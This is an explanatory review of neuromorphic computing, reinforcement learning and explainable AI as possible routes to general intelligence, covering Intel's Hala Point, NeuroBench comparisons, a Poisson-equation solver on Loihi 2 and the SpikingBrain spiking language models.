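# Neuromorphic computing, reinforcement learning and explainable AI as pathways toward general intelligence

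## The three approaches and what "pathway" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Of the many proposed routes to it, reviews of the field often mention three together: neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware modeled on nervous systems; reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error; and explainable AI, which gives people reasons for what a system does. The first concerns hardware, the second training, and the third people's understanding of the system, so an engineer could use all three on the same system.

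### What each approach changes

Most current work under all three headings deals with neural networks. A neural network is a large formula that chains together many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the curve. Large language models have billions of weights, which a training program sets automatically. The program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For a language model, most of this happens in *pretraining*, when the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The network stores what it learns in its weights and not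 in explicit symbols or rules, as Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in a survey of brain-inspired AI.

An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor in separate places, and a neural network running on it spends much of its time and energy moving numbers between the two. *Neuromorphic computing* is hardware that borrows features of nervous systems, chiefly memory placed beside computation and units that communicate in spikes. A spike is a brief pulse that a unit sends only once its input has built up past a threshold. Spikes allow event-driven computation, in which a part of the chip that receives no input does almost no work. The field goes back to Carver Mead, who built circuits in the late 1980s that imitated the early stages of vision. Not every chip called neuromorphic relies on both features. IBM's NorthPole saves energy by running a network without fetching anything from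 memory outside the chip, and Shankar and colleagues put its energy efficiency at about 25 times that of leading graphics processors on image recognition. But a chip that runs the same network with the same weights gives essentially the same answers, only with less electricity.

*Reinforcement learning* is a way of finding the weights. In a given situation, the learner, or *agent*, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well things went. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, now usually a neural network. Over many tries, the training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In chess, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss; nobody has to supply the correct moves. In a language model, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward can come from a person's rating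 or an automatic check of the final answer. Pretraining, by contrast, always compares the model's output with a right answer, the text that the human author wrote next. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of AGI research, lists limits of reinforcement learning, including that it needs a great deal of experience and that designers can misspecify the reward, so that the agent gets good at something they did not want.

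*Explainable AI* usually studies a trained network without changing its weights. Someone with access can read every weight and still not know why the network rejected a particular loan application. Krichmar, Olds and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, describe this as the black-box problem: deep networks are easy to fool and provide no explanation for their predictions. Some methods work from outside the network, either by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes or by highlighting the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computation. Researchers also try to build networks with interpretable parts from the start, though Shankar and colleagues judge that versions which scale and stay accurate are at an early stage. The shared concern with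 all of these methods is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation can be false, and the outside methods become less faithful when the inputs drift away from the training data.

### Where the grouping comes from

The habit of listing these approaches side by side comes from review articles, and the grouping is less precise than it looks. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi, 2025) says that innovations such as neuromorphic computing and reinforcement learning stem from AGI aspirations, "even if they do not achieve AGI itself". The third item on its list is AI decision-making, not explainable AI. It supports the sentence with a single citation, to a paper on AI for digital sustainability, and the sentence describes the origins of Mead's vision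 circuits rather poorly. The claim is also about why people developed these tools, so it could be true even if none of the tools leads to AGI.

Qureshi and colleagues do cover all three approaches, and they make bolder claims. They call reinforcement learning "a natural candidate for AGI" because it can cope with changing environments that the agent only partly understands. They include spiking networks for the way they handle timing and events. They also argue that explainability can no longer be an afterthought, and that a general system should be able to give its reasons along with its decisions. They are arguing for what a general system should contain, and did not build systems with and without these parts to compare them. Their low opinion of language models dates from mid-2025 and cites GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 among its examples, so it deserves less weight now.

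Shankar and colleagues make the most committed case for the brain, in a paper that grew out of a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia. They argue that next-word prediction has produced impressive systems with shallow understanding, weak causal reasoning and no body, whereas the brain generalises from little data, adapts as it goes and combines the senses. They therefore call for "biologically grounded AGI", which would copy the way the brain is organised, including its modular structure and its *plasticity*, the capacity of connections to change with use. The approach is attractive because the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. But the brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, and Shankar and colleagues do not identify which of its many features produce the generality and which are just how biology had to do it. Spikes, for example,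 might matter a great deal, or they might just be an efficient way for living cells to send signals over a distance.

The method of Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi gives a fair idea of how far a literature review can settle questions like that. In January 2025 they searched the titles and abstracts in the Dimensions database for phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI", and found 2,545 papers. An automatic classifier kept the 354 that touched on one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Excluding preprints, editorials, monographs and non-English papers left 199, which two experts cut to 191. Software then mapped which keywords occur together. For instance, "spiking neural networks" appeared in the energy papers of 2023, and "reinforcement learning" in the education papers of 2021.

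A map like this is decent evidence of what researchers write about but hardly any evidence of what works, because a keyword can spread when a method succeeds, when funders favor it, or when it fails in an interesting way. The map is also weaker for excluding preprints, where a lot of AI research first appears. Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi concede that one database may miss relevant work and that clustering can oversimplify a field that crosses disciplines. Reviews are still useful for finding the claims, disagreements and experiments worth reading. A review could in principle test a route to AGI by pooling many comparable experiments, but this is not possible while experimenters disagree about what they are measuring.

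### Two definitions of AGI, and two yardsticks

In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe AGI as matching or exceeding human cognitive abilities "across any task", but add that academics do not agree on what would qualify.

One of them defines intelligence by performance across many environments. Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi use a version of it: an agent has general intelligence if it can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments without programming for each task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007. For a policy π,

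intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple worlds therefore count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the result exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, so the formula serves as an ideal and not as a test.

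The other idea, skill-acquisition efficiency, comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. As Shankar and colleagues summarise it, he separates skill at a task from the ability to pick up new skills with little prior knowledge. A system that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled, but on Chollet's account its intelligence depends on how much practice and built-in knowledge it needed to reach that skill.

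The choice between the two definitions matters most for reinforcement learning. Under the performance definition, reinforcement learning looks like the most direct pathway, almost by construction, because Legg and Hutter's formula adds up a reinforcement learner's score over every possible world and doesn't penalize practice before the scoring starts. Under Chollet's definition, all that practice counts against it. Reinforcement learning could still do well if the system it produces then learns unfamiliar tasks from a handful of examples. The evidence would have to come from those later tasks, not the ones it trained on.

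Neuromorphic hardware does not directly count as progress under the performance definition. More energy-efficient computation helps only if people use it to train or run more capable systems. It doesn't directly count under Chollet's definition either, which concerns how efficiently a system learns from experience. NorthPole's 25-fold gain is in energy efficiency, and a network running on a more energy-efficient chip can still need just as many training examples. A brain-like learning rule that got more out of each example would count, but that would be an advance in algorithms, which might run just as well on ordinary processors.

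Explainable AI does not raise a system's score under either definition, because explaining a network does not change it. It may help with the scoring, though. Applying Chollet's definition requires knowing how much prior knowledge a system had, and examining its internals could help show whether an answer came from reasoning or memory. If a general system must be able to justify itself, as Qureshi and colleagues hold, then explanation is in effect part of the definition and therefore indispensable.

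Two current measurements roughly match these ideas. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, descends from a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test his definition. It measures how well a system adapts to something new by placing it in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so that it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the system.

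### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

"Pathway" can mean that an approach would lead to AGI on its own (*sufficient*), that AGI can't be reached without it (*necessary*), or that it helps but is neither sufficient nor necessary (*contributing*). Writers switch between these meanings, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

One sufficiency claim is that a reinforcement learner, given a rich enough world, a sensible reward and enough time, would come to match people with no human text and no new hardware. Only a working system could establish this. Failures do not refute it, since a defender can always reply that the world was not rich enough or the training too short. "Natural candidate for AGI" sounds somewhat like a sufficiency claim, but Qureshi and colleagues also include planning, language-model reasoning and human feedback, so they are defending a contribution claim.

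Researchers who start from the brain often claim that emulating or understanding it is necessary for general intelligence. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, refer to a long-held view that AGI must emulate the human brain. In *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a group of neuroscientists call an understanding of brain mechanisms "essential" for AI that is explainable and eventually more general. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* gives the fullest argument, claiming that engineers cannot build AGI without working out what lets people learn from so little data. The argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, a result of David Wolpert and William Macready which implies that no learning algorithm is efficient on every possible problem. An algorithm that learns fast must therefore owe its speed to assumptions that suit the problems it meets.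 Stronger assumptions make learning easier but fit fewer problems. The brain seems to have found a good compromise, so engineers should find out which assumptions it relies on.

This is a good argument for having the right assumptions, but it does not show that they can only come from the brain. Pretraining on human writing might also supply a workable set, and the same paper's complaint that AI needs freshly assembled data for each task no longer fits language models well. The claim that the brain's principles are necessary could at least be refuted by one general system built on other principles, whereas a claim that they are sufficient could not be refuted that way. The argument also concerns the brain's learning principles, so somebody could accept all of it and see no need for a neuromorphic chip.

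Contribution is the most modest claim and the easiest to test. Suppose a network that reads X-rays has learned to recognise the hospital's marker in the corner of the image instead of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and ordinary accuracy figures will not reveal it if the test images carry the same markers. An explanation method that highlights the corner lets the engineers spot the problem, crop the images and retrain, and the next network should do better on patients from other hospitals. Explainable AI has then contributed to generality through the engineers who used the explanation. Researchers could test this by comparing teams that had the explanations with teams that did not. Qureshi and colleagues make a stronger claim, closer to necessity, when they call explainability "a foundational component of general intelligence", and the X-ray case does not support it.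 There is also reason to doubt it, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and often cannot say why they did what they did.

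## Intel's Hala Point: a billion spiking neurons in hardware

Hala Point is a research computer about the size of a microwave oven that can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Intel announced it in April 2024, calling it the world's largest neuromorphic system, and sent the first one to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that runs large scientific simulations. If copying the brain's hardware is a pathway to general intelligence, machines of this size should show roughly how far engineers have got.

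### How a spiking neuron works

Most spiking networks use a simple model called the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. Each neuron keeps a running total, its *potential*, which drains away over time unless new input tops it up. At every time step the potential changes as follows:

v(t) = λ · v(t − 1) + I(t)

Here v is the potential and λ is the fraction of it that remains from one step to the next. I is the new input, the sum of the weights of the connections that just delivered a spike. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its potential drops back.

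Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and an input of 0.3 arrives at every step. The potential starts at 0.3, rises to 0.57 (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3), then 0.813, then 1.03, so the neuron fires on the fourth step. Some designs then set the potential to zero, while others subtract the threshold and keep the remaining 0.03. If the input doubles to 0.6, the neuron fires on the second step. If the input is only 0.05, the neuron never fires, because the potential levels off at 0.5, where the leak cancels the input.

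A stronger steady input therefore makes the neuron fire more often. The timing of spikes also matters. If two spikes worth 0.6 each arrive three steps apart, enough of the first remains for the second to push the potential over the threshold (0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.6 = 1.04). If they arrive four steps apart, the total peaks at 0.99 and the neuron doesn't fire. The ordinary unit described in the previous section has no such memory, so the same inputs always give the same output.

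### Where the energy savings come from

Since a spike is all or nothing, a neuron that receives one only adds that connection's weight to its potential, with no multiplication. Connections without a spike need no arithmetic. An ordinary unit with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 multiplications every time it runs. If only 20 of a spiking neuron's 1,000 inputs spike in a given step, the neuron does 20 additions, plus a small update for its leak.

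Oliver Rhodes's group at the University of Manchester turns this into lower power by putting processors to sleep when no spikes are coming in, he told Scallan (2026) in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. The method works best when little is happening, as when a camera points at an empty corridor. A task that keeps most of the neurons busy most of the time gains little from event-driven hardware.

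The other saving comes from keeping memory close to computation. Loihi 2, the Intel chip inside Hala Point, spreads small blocks of conventional memory among its cores, so each core's weights are nearby. Some experimental chips compute inside the memory itself, storing each weight as the conductance of a tiny device in a grid. A voltage applied to the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the devices on one wire add up, so the grid computes a weighted sum without moving any weights. However, the devices vary and the arithmetic is imprecise. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) places such chips further from commercial use than digital ones like Loihi 2.

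Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the brain's grey matter also uses far more power to send signals (about 1.67 watts) than to compute with them (about 0.05 watts). The brain can sustain this because its total power use is so small. Engineers who want to copy the brain's efficiency therefore have good reason to work on moving data less, whether or not they use spikes.

### How spiking networks learn

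The rule closest to biology is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the weight changes by

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive, and Δw = −B · e^(Δt/τ) when Δt is negative

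where A and B set the size of the changes and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. A connection that regularly helps to make the next neuron fire grows stronger. The rule suits neuromorphic chips because it is *local*: updating a connection takes only the spike times of the two neurons it joins. But it has no information about whether the result is useful. A network that follows it will pick up whatever patterns recur in its input, including ones that have nothing to do with the task.

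A *reward-modulated* version adds that information. Instead of changing the weight immediately, each connection keeps a fading record of the change that spike timing would have made. When a reward arrives, every weight moves by

Δw = η · R · e

where η is a learning rate, R is the reward, often measured against what the network usually gets, and e is what remains of the record. If a robot turns left and finds its charger a second later, the connections that fired just before the turn still have a record, and the reward strengthens them. This is a form of reinforcement learning that a chip could run by itself while in use. Its weakness is that all the connections receive the same reward signal. With a handful of neurons, trial and error soon sorts out which connections deserved the credit, but with a billion it takes very long, because the effect of any one connection disappears among the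 effects of all the others.

Conventional training avoids this problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It multiplies the slopes of all the steps from the weight to the output. This method fails with spiking neurons because their slopes are almost always zero. If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and a potential of 0.98, raising one of its weights by 0.001 still produces no spike, so the output does not change and the slope is zero. The slope is also zero at every other potential except exactly 1, where the output jumps and no slope exists. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the result does not show that the neuron was close to firing.

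A *surrogate gradient* gets around this by replacing the spike's slope with that of a smooth curve when the training program works backwards through the network. The network still runs with real spikes. One common choice for the slope is 1/(1 + 10·|v − 1|)². For the neuron at 0.98 this gives about 0.69, so its weights change a lot, while for a neuron at 0.3 it gives about 0.016. The gradient is only approximate, but it works well enough for researchers to train spiking networks with standard deep learning tools. They can also train an ordinary network first and convert it into a spiking one.

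These methods usually run on conventional hardware. Loihi and Manchester's SpiNNaker chips can learn on the chip, but Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors run models trained elsewhere, often on graphics processors. The finished system may resemble a brain when it runs, even though its weights were not learned in a brain-like way. This weakens the argument that such hardware will bring the brain's ability to learn from little data.

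### A billion neurons against 86 billion

Hala Point contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with a total of 140,544 neuromorphic cores. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and consumes at most 2,600 watts. Each core stores the potentials of about 8,000 neurons in its memory and updates them all, so the neurons are not separate circuits. A core holds fewer neurons when they are more complicated. In one Sandia program, where every neuron tracks several quantities besides its potential, a core has room for only about 512.

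A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Matching the neurons would take 75 Hala Points and 195 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times the brain's power. Matching the synapses would be harder, because a neuron in the brain has over 1,000 on average and Hala Point has room for about 111 per neuron. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, matching them would take about 780 machines and 2 megawatts. Estimates of the number of synapses vary a lot, and Shankar and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁵ would raise the total to about 7,800 machines and 20 megawatts. These power figures assume that each machine draws its maximum, so they overstate what it would use with most of its neurons inactive. They also don't account for speed, and Intel reports that Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does.

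Neither count measures ability. Hala Point has the same number of neurons whether its weights are random or trained, but only the trained version could do anything useful. Its neurons are also simpler than living ones, which have branches that process signals separately and a chemistry that changes over hours. The leaky integrate-and-fire model omits most of this. Intel compares the machine's capacity to an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, but nobody has shown that it has either animal's abilities. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues list the larger SpiNNaker2 at 5.2 billion neurons and expect systems with more than 10 billion by 2026. They consider neuron counts a natural way to track progress but warn that these counts miss much of what makes the hardware distinctive. Their chart omits IBM's NorthPole because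 neurons are not its basic units.

Intel also said Hala Point can perform up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. In Katti and colleagues' table, a single Loihi 2 chip reaches the same figure, compared with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor. But the H100 performs over 100 times as many operations per second in total as the Loihi 2 chip. According to the small print, Intel got its figure by feeding random noise to a network of 14,784 layers after removing 90% of its connections. Since the network had no task to perform, its accuracy couldn't be measured, and the test doesn't show whether a useful network would still work after losing so many connections.

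### A differential equation on Loihi 2

In *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Sandia researchers Theilman and Aimone (2025) programmed Loihi 2 to solve the Poisson equation, a problem whose answer can be checked. The equation describes gravitational and electrostatic fields, among other things. Engineers usually solve such equations by covering the object with a mesh of small triangles, which turns the problem into a large set of simultaneous equations, Ax = b, with an unknown value at each mesh point. Each point interacts only with its neighbors, so nearly all the entries of A are zero.

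Theilman and Aimone assigned 8 or 16 neurons to each point. Each spike from half of them raises the estimate at that point slightly, and each spike from the other half lowers it. The entries of A set the weights between neighboring points, b sets a constant input to each neuron, and the network settles into a firing pattern that represents the solution. They started from an existing model of how brain networks might control movement, but a direct copy always settled slightly off the right answer. They fixed this by having each neuron accumulate its remaining error over time, much as cruise control adds throttle for as long as a car is going too slowly.

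They tested the chip on a disc problem with a known exact solution, using meshes of 103 to 967 points. Its answers differed from those of a standard solver by about 4% on average and about 8% at most. The likely cause is the chip's low precision, since it stores weights in only 8 bits and the same network matched the solver much more closely when they simulated it on an ordinary processor. On the smallest mesh, the version with 16 neurons per point did not settle reliably.

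The ordinary processor was faster. One conventional method took between half as long as Loihi 2 and about as long, and a better one, conjugate gradient, was 10 to 20 times as fast as the chip. Theilman and Aimone claim an advantage in energy. For a mesh of about 1,000 points, they estimate that Loihi 2 used between 0.05 and 0.3 joules and conjugate gradient about 0.5. They measured the chip's energy, excluding the energy needed to move data in and out, but assumed that the processor, a 2012 server model, drew 100 watts. The processor also worked to a tighter tolerance, so some of its energy went into accuracy that the chip did not deliver. They expect the advantage to grow with the size of the problem, but their upper estimates do not show this. With about 20,000 mesh points on 32 chips, Loihi 2 needed around 15 joules and the processor 20, a proportionally smaller saving than on the smaller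 mesh.

Sandia Lab News (2026) called neuromorphic computers "surprisingly adept" at this kind of mathematics. It is surprising that a network of spiking neurons can do it at all, and the method scales well across many cores, which matters for large simulations. But the network does not learn, because Theilman and Aimone calculated every weight from the equation in advance. They consider this an advantage, since engineers can then rely on the established theory of the method. The result is promising for scientific computing but provides very little evidence about general intelligence.

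### Spiking and conventional systems on the same tasks

Researchers often test neuromorphic systems on tasks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), from a large collaboration that includes several Intel researchers, sets out common tasks and measurements and reports first results for both kinds of system. The spiking networks in the top three rows ran as simulations on conventional computers, and the last two rows compare actual chips.

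| Task | Spiking system | Conventional baseline | Spiking result | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new spoken words from five examples each | Recurrent spiking network | Convolutional network | 75.3% correct | 89.3% correct |
| Find cars, two-wheelers and pedestrians in event-camera video | Partly spiking network | Recurrent convolutional network | 0.271 precision | 0.429 precision |
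| Predict finger speed from recordings of two monkeys' brains | Small spiking network | Small ordinary network | R² of 0.593 and 0.568 | R² of 0.593 and 0.558 |
| Tell an airport, street, bus and park apart by sound | Xylo audio chip | Arduino microcontroller | 79.9% correct | 79.6% correct |
| Find the largest set of unconnected points in a graph | Loihi 2 | Desktop processor | Handles larger problems within 0.01 seconds | Better solutions given 10 seconds or more |

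The spoken-word test is the most relevant to general intelligence because it resembles Chollet's idea of learning a new skill from little experience. Each network first learned 100 words in five languages from 500 examples of each word. It then had to learn ten new words in each of ten more languages, one language at a time, without forgetting the old words. On the new words, the spiking network got 57% right and the conventional one 80%. Both used the same method to add words, so the method does not explain the difference. Yik and colleagues suspect that the spiking network had learned less general features of speech from the first 100 words, and that converting the audio into spikes may have lost information. The result does not suggest that spikes by themselves make a network learn more like a person, though these are first attempts and somebody may build a much better spiking network.

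The spiking network did not clearly reduce computation on this task either. It needed far fewer operations per step than the conventional network, but it took 200 steps to process a one-second recording and performed about nine times as many operations in total, though its additions use less energy than multiplications. In the camera task, the conventional network's units output zero 63% of the time, yet the network still had to do 87% of its arithmetic, largely because a standard adjustment between layers turned the zeros into other numbers, so the calculations that used them could not be skipped.

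The spiking network showed its greatest advantage on the monkey recordings, where it had to predict how fast a monkey's finger was moving from brain activity recorded by 96 or 192 electrodes. It was as accurate as the ordinary network, but used 276 additions per prediction instead of 3,836 multiplications for one animal, and 551 additions instead of 6,103 multiplications for the other. This would be valuable in an implant, which has to run continuously on very little power. Spikes may suit this task partly because the signal comes from neurons.

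SynSense's Xylo used 33 times less energy per sound classified than the Arduino, after subtracting each device's idle consumption, but took 84 milliseconds to the Arduino's 45. The Arduino is a cheap general-purpose board, and a conventional chip designed for audio would be harder to beat. On the graph problem, Loihi 2 drew 37 times less power than the best solver on the desktop processor. It could handle problems four times as large within a hundredth of a second, but the desktop processor found better solutions with ten seconds or more. Loihi 2 might therefore suit a robot that has to replan its route many times a second, but not a company that schedules its deliveries overnight.

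Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, describes a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that computes inside its memory and reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in under half a second. The team says this is 50 to 478 times faster than systems built on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. Chik gives no accuracy figure and reports only that the lead scientist, Yang Yuchao, says the chip renders the folds accurately. Accuracy would matter to a surgeon at least as much as speed. The chip could be a real advance for medicine, but one would expect hardware built around a single task to do that task much faster, and the speed-up doesn't show how the chip would perform on other tasks.

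### Waiting for an AlexNet

Kudithipudi and colleagues believe that neuromorphic computing is "on the cusp" of its "AlexNet moment". The neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, after decades of limited success for neural networks, and persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. It needed only two graphics processors, so the breakthrough for neuromorphic computing might also come from a small machine. Several of the review's contributors work at Intel, Sandia or SpiNNcloud, which sells SpiNNaker2, so they know the machines well but also have a stake in the forecast.

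Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Programmers lack the convenient software that made deep learning easy to adopt, and a model written for one neuromorphic chip often will not run on another. Users struggle to find applications where the hardware has a clear advantage. Quantum computing attracted billions of dollars partly because of a proof that a quantum computer could factor large numbers far faster than any known conventional method. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof for an important problem. Its supporters can only cite the brain as evidence, and Kudithipudi and colleagues question whether neurons and synapses are what engineers should copy.

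Engineers who build the chips describe a more lasting problem. In July 2026, Paul Detterer of the Belgian research institute imec said its first spiking chips were highly efficient but had few applications (IO+, *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip*, 2026). imec's hardware for computing inside memory was likewise efficient at one application but hard to reuse for others. The institute now combines specialized circuits with more flexible ones that can run ordinary AI models. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be most useful in sensors, small robots and other devices with tight power limits, and cite a Loihi chip that controls an insect-sized drone. They think data centers are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside graphics processors in the near term.

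In both accounts, the chips are efficient but have few uses. The accounts differ on why. If the main problem is immature software, better tools should bring more uses, and the comparison with AlexNet is fair. But if the efficiency comes from specialisation, as Detterer's experience suggests, making the chips more general will sacrifice some of the energy savings that justified them. The AlexNet comparison also makes neuromorphic computing look stronger than it is in one respect. AlexNet ran on graphics processors that companies were already mass-producing for video games, and its advantage was accuracy, which mattered to everyone who worked on images. The best neuromorphic results so far match conventional accuracy at lower power, which matters for a hearing aid or a drone but gives a researcher with access to a data center little reason to switch. Even a small spiking system that clearly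 beat conventional networks at learning new words from five examples would be much closer to what AlexNet did.

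## SpikingBrain: language models that compute with spikes

The spiking networks in the NeuroBench tests were small and did one task each. SpikingBrain is an attempt to use spikes in large language models, which already handle a wide range of tasks. A team led by the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released version 1.0 in September 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 76 billion weights, and version 2.0, with 5 billion, in April 2026. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 7-billion-weight model starts answering a prompt of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) over 100 times sooner than a conventional model, though none of this speedup comes from spikes. They also calculate that the model's arithmetic could use over 40 times less energy, with spikes accounting for only part of the saving.

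### Converting an existing model

Pan and colleagues built SpikingBrain from Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They kept most of its weights but replaced its *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. They then continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens to adapt the weights to the change. For the larger model, they also copied part of most layers into 16 "experts", which started out identical and diverged during training. For each token, the model runs one of these experts plus another that is always active, so it uses only about 12 billion of its 76 billion weights at a time.

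Training such a model from scratch takes around 10 trillion tokens, so converting an existing model needed less than 2% of the usual data. Most of SpikingBrain's knowledge comes from Qwen2.5's conventional pretraining, so this doesn't show that spiking networks learn from less data. Adding the spikes can be the last step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, with 128 text samples to calibrate the rounding.

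The team trained SpikingBrain on graphics processors rather than neuromorphic chips. Version 1.0 used hundreds of processors from the Chinese company MetaX, partly because the team wanted to show that large models do not need Nvidia hardware. Version 2.0 used Nvidia's A100s.

### Linear attention

In a conventional language model, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token t, the model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

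o_t = Σ exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ exp(q_t · k_s)

where both sums run over every token s up to t. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. This is precise but expensive. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model has to keep every earlier key and value in memory.

*Linear attention* drops the exponential and the division. The model can then add each token's key and value to a table S of fixed size, and apply the query to the table instead of to every earlier token:

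S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t and o_t = q_t S_t

Each new token now takes the same amount of work regardless of how much text precedes it. But a fixed-size table cannot hold everything, so the details of a long text become hard to tell apart. SpikingBrain-7B therefore alternates linear layers with layers that use ordinary attention over only the most recent 4,000 or so tokens. The 76-billion-parameter model combines linear and ordinary attention in every layer, and in four of its 28 layers the ordinary attention can cover the whole text.

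Pan and colleagues compare the table to human memory, which also compresses what it takes in. The comparison is reasonable, but conventional models such as Qwen3-Next mix types of attention in a similar way without spikes.

### From an activation to a spike train

An *activation* is the number that a unit passes on to the next layer. SpikingBrain turns each activation x into a whole number of spikes, s:

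threshold = (average size of the layer's activations) / k

s = x / threshold, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here k is a setting, normally 3, that controls how many spikes the model produces. If the activations entering a layer have an average absolute value of 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Dividing an activation of 1.05 by this threshold gives 5.25, which rounds to a count of 5. An activation of −0.43 gives a count of −2, and one of 0.07 gives 0. The threshold adapts to the input, so if every activation doubled, the threshold would double too and the counts would stay the same. With a fixed threshold, many neurons would fire constantly or not at all.

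The model can then write each count as a *spike train*, a series of spikes and silences. The simplest way to send a 5 is to spike five times, but binary takes fewer steps. Since 5 is 4 + 1, the neuron spikes at the step worth 1, stays silent at the step worth 2 and spikes at the step worth 4. A count of −2 needs one negative spike at the step worth 2, and a count of 0 needs no spikes.

If the connection to the next neuron has a weight of 0.3, the two spikes for 5 add 0.3 and 1.2, for a total of 1.5. The chip gets 1.2 from 0.3 by shifting binary digits, which takes much less computation than multiplying. Multiplying the total by the threshold of 0.2 gives 0.3. The exact answer is 1.05 × 0.3, or 0.315, and the difference is the rounding error. Each receiving neuron multiplies by the threshold only once, after adding up the spikes from all its connections. In SpikingBrain-7B, an activation produces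 1.13 spikes on average, and 18.4% of activations produce none. With three time steps per activation, about 69% of the steps are silent.

Unlike Hala Point's neurons, these don't leak, and they carry nothing over from one token to the next. Their time steps only represent an integer as a series of spikes. On a graphics processor, the program skips the steps and multiplies by the integer directly, with the same result. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the integers and the spikes "mathematically isomorphic".

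Engineers already round activations to small integers so that conventional models need fewer computing resources, a technique called *quantization*. Writing those integers as spikes does not change the model's answers. The only possible benefit is energy savings, which require a chip that uses less energy to process spikes than integers.

### Scores against the source models

Pan and colleagues tested the 1.0 models before adding spikes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8%, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (65.7%) but below Qwen2.5-7B (74.2%). On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, it scored 69.8%, compared with Qwen's 81.6%. It easily beat Llama on C-Eval, but Llama was trained on little Chinese text. The 76-billion-weight model came closer to Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from, scoring 73.6% on MMLU to Qwen's 75.3% in a separate run. It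 also beat Mixtral, a conventional model with a similar number of active weights, which scored 71.2%. However, it has ten times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B and did not beat it on any of the five tests in the comparison.

Adding spikes and rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the average score on seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger. Raising k from 2 to 4 increased the smaller model's average from 67.4% to 69.4% but reduced the share of silent steps from 73% to 66%.

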